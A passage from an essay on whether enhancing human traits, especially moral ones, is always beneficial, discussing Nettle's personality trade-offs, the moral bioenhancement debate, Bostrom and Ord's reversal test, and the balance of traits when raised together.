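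Finally, people may have tools that evolution lacked. No amount of selection for good hearing would have let anyone hear a voice on another continent, but a radio does. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this argument, since evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do.

None of these answers supports maximising a trait. Aristotle's curve still has a peak under new conditions, though in a different place. A brain that used a little more energy might now be an advantage, but one that used ten times as much would need twice the energy the whole resting body uses today.

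Daniel Nettle, a British behavioural scientist, used similar reasoning in 2006 to explain why people differ so much in personality. If one level of a trait were best everywhere, selection should have removed most of the inherited differences. He suggested that more of each of the five main personality traits brings both benefits and costs:

| Trait | Benefits of more | Costs of more |
|---|---|---|
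| Extraversion | More partners and allies, more exploration | Accidents, less stable families |
| Neuroticism | Alertness to danger, striving | Stress, depression, strained relationships |
| Openness | Creativity | Strange beliefs, psychosis |
| Conscientiousness | Planning ahead, longer life | Missed opportunities, rigidity |
| Agreeableness | Understanding others, harmonious relationships | Being cheated, forgoing one's own advantage |

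Some of Nettle's evidence came from animals. Among great tits, a common European bird, bold explorers survived better in some years and cautious birds in others, and males and females showed opposite patterns. In his own survey of 545 British adults, extraverts had had more sexual partners but were more likely to have been in hospital.

This supports Hume's view that the best degree of a trait depends on the situation. It is weaker support for the claim that the maximum is pathological, because Nettle was counting disadvantages for reproduction. A conscientious woman who misses the chance of an affair is at a disadvantage in his sense, but she may be glad she missed it.

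The argument may not fit every trait, either. Lars Penke and colleagues replied in 2007 that differences in intelligence probably persist instead because slightly harmful mutations appear faster than selection can remove them. More intelligence would then usually be better, with no hidden drawback to offset it. That agrees with the large studies that found no level at which a high IQ began to hurt.

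### Improving people's morals

Many philosophers have discussed deliberately enhancing moral traits. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) defines moral enhancement as technological intervention that one can reasonably expect to improve people's moral motives or behaviour. The best-known argument for it comes from Persson and Savulescu, who wrote about correcting the biases of empathy. They think humans evolved to cooperate in small groups and lack the motives to deal with global warming or nuclear weapons. Technology also gives more and more people the power to kill on a vast scale. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%. If moral enhancement halved each person's chance, the overall chance would still be about 39%, and the people who most needed enhancement would be the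 least likely to volunteer for it.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued against proposals to enhance moral traits biologically in two 2015 papers, "Moral Bioenhancement Is Dangerous" and "Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe". Moral judgement depends on several traits, including empathy and reasoning. Agar thought that sustained reflection usually improves them together, whereas a drug or genetic change would strengthen some and leave others mostly unchanged. The person would probably become worse at moral thinking, even if the strengthened trait is good in itself.

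Agar was especially worried about utilitarianism. Suppose a utilitarian argument convinced a surgeon that she should kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. She almost certainly couldn't go through with it. Agar thought that such psychological limits now protect people from what utilitarianism might require. If a treatment strengthened her reasoning, or her concern for the total number of lives, but left her horror of killing too weak to stop her, she might kill the visitor.

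This has some support from the brain-damaged patients who were more willing than other people to approve of smothering a baby. The support is only indirect, because nobody had strengthened the patients' reasoning.

A utilitarian can reply that a better reasoner would leave the visitor alone, because if the killing became known, people would avoid hospitals. The surgeon saves a net four lives, but if ten people then died because they were afraid to see a doctor, she would have made things worse. This is a good reply to the example as it stands, but it is less reassuring when secrecy seems certain, or when the surgeon merely believes that it is. Her horror of killing protects the visitor even when she has made a mistake, much as Huck's sympathy protected Jim.

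Agar's argument is strongest against raising traits beyond the human range. He objected less to helping people whose moral capacities fall well below normal, since ordinary people show what to aim for. But ordinary people may be poorly balanced. If the students who moved the sick child up the waiting list cared too little about the other children, strengthening that concern would have made them more balanced.

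Defenders of moral enhancement also deny that they want to strengthen one trait in isolation. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice, and to use technology alongside moral education. Tom Douglas, who began defending moral enhancement in 2008, focused on weakening emotions that interfere with acting morally, such as racial aversion and impulses to violence. This avoids making any good trait extreme, though a man with no aggression might fail to defend someone under attack. Brian Earp, Douglas and Savulescu later agreed that more empathy is not always better. They suggested improving people's ability to raise or lower their responses as the situation requires. This would answer Agar's objection, but such an ability is close to practical wisdom, which nobody knows how to produce with a drug.

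Actual drugs have much smaller and less certain effects. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that one dose of an antidepressant that increases serotonin made volunteers less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several. This is the opposite of what Agar feared, but the volunteers also became less likely to reject unfair offers of money, so the drug did not improve their moral behaviour in general. Early studies linked the hormone oxytocin with trust and generosity, but a much larger experiment with 677 men in 2020 found that it did not increase trust overall.

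Fabiano defends moral enhancement but accepts much of the case for caution. A drug that made people more cooperative might also make them favour their own group more, which could increase conflict between groups. Changes to motives may also be hard to reverse, because they can alter whether the person wants to reverse them. Fabiano still concludes that moral enhancement is extremely desirable if a form of virtue theory guides it, partly because such guidance would keep traits in the right balance.

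### Would less be better?

Agar's critics can ask why the present amount of a moral trait should be the right one. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general version of this question, the reversal test. Under this test, someone who thinks that raising a trait would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level can't be improved on. If they can't explain this, they may simply prefer whatever already exists.

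There is good evidence that people have such a preference. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate and could then swap it for the other. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had been given.

Some people pass the test by saying that less of a trait would be better. Robison (2014) argues that people have gradually extended moral concern to more and more distant others, and that this feels so good that they cannot see the danger. Robison expects this to lead to sincere but increasingly harmful policies, and proposes using genetic engineering to reduce moral concern, but doubts that a democracy would ever do it. The view is extreme and resembles the complaints about "suicidal empathy", but it can't be a mere preference for the present level of concern.

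Others can answer the test by giving a reason why the present level is special. Evolution may have put it near the best point, and Bostrom and Sandberg's question is useful for considering that possibility. There is a hint of such a pattern in Williams syndrome, in which a stretch of DNA is missing. People with an extra copy of that stretch are also often anxious and intellectually disabled, and some are autistic. Both losing and duplicating the stretch cause problems, but so many genes are involved that this is weak evidence about any single trait. Bostrom and Ord also accepted that the burden of making a change and the risk of unknown harm can be good reasons to leave a trait alone.

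They devised a further test to separate these reasons from bias. Suppose a chemical that slightly damages the brain gets into the water supply and cannot be removed. Doctors protect everyone with a safe, permanent treatment that raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become cleverer unless the government puts something harmful in the water. Hardly anyone would want the government to do that, so people who would reject the same increase in intelligence today should explain why. They might point to the cost or risk of the change, but they can no longer say that the higher level would be bad in itself.

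Even someone who fails both tests has no reason to want the maximum. Suppose a trait at level *x*, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a value of 10*x* – *x*². If people are now at 3, the value is 21. Lowering the trait to 2 gives 16 and raising it to 4 gives 24, so someone who opposed every change would be wrong. But the best level is 5, and the maximum gives a value of 0, which is worse than the current level. The reversal test applies to the next step, and someone who accepts that step has to apply the test again at the new level.

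People also differ in how much of a trait they already have. Extra boldness might be good for someone who never leaves the harbour but fatal for Anna. An argument that the average level is best would give cautious people a reason to change, even if it gave others a reason to stay as they are.

### Raising traits together

If a trait does harm because other traits are too low to match it, the solution seems to be to raise them all. Suppose *x* is how sociable someone is, *y* is how well she understands other people, and their combined value is *x* + *y* – (*x* – *y*)², so that a mismatch reduces the value. With one unit of each, the value is 2. If sociability alone rises to 3, the value falls to 0, but if understanding also rises to 3, the value becomes 6. In this example, a high level of either trait is not harmful in itself.

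A simulation in *Moral Enhancement* gives a similar result for concern for oneself and for others. Its agents played simple games and could change how much weight they gave each player's benefit. A pure altruist counted only the other player's benefit, a pure individualist counted only its own, and a "prosocial" agent weighted the two equally. Against opponents with typically human preferences, an altruist could do more for others by also counting its own benefit, and an individualist could do better for itself by caring more about others. A prosocial agent could not gain by changing its weights.

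Pure altruism can be self-defeating. For example, two people who each care only about the other may both refuse the last seat in a lifeboat, which then leaves with the seat empty. If each valued both lives equally, either could take the seat.

In the simulation, when nothing removed agents with very low benefits, a population could also settle into wanting bad results for everyone, themselves included. Their preferences fitted together perfectly and they were highly satisfied. So balance among motives is not enough, because the motives can all be directed at something terrible. Raising courage, calm and cleverness together would make Kant's villain more dangerous than raising any one of them alone.

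Enhancing every trait in proportion may not keep them in balance either. If an animal doubles in height, length and width, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section of its leg bones is only four times as large. Each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load, so a mouse the size of an elephant would need proportionally thicker legs. Minds may have similar limits. Someone who noticed ten times as much suffering and reasoned ten times as fast might still have only twenty-four hours a day to help.

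Enhancing practical wisdom along with the other traits would help, as Plato's argument about wisdom suggests, because a wise person could notice when another trait had grown beyond the point of being useful. But someone has to choose the changes before anyone has gained that wisdom. Yudkowsky warned that people who altered themselves in many small steps might not notice their goals shifting, because they would judge each result with an already changed mind.

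Large changes to many traits also raise the question of who benefits. Yudkowsky thought that making someone a hundred times as smart in one step would amount to erasing her and putting someone else in her place. Fabiano makes a related point about moral traits. People want to live in a more cooperative society themselves, so a society of radically altered successors would only partly satisfy that wish. If Anna became perfectly bold, wise, kind and calm overnight, the lifeboat would have an excellent skipper, but it might be hard to say that Anna had benefited.
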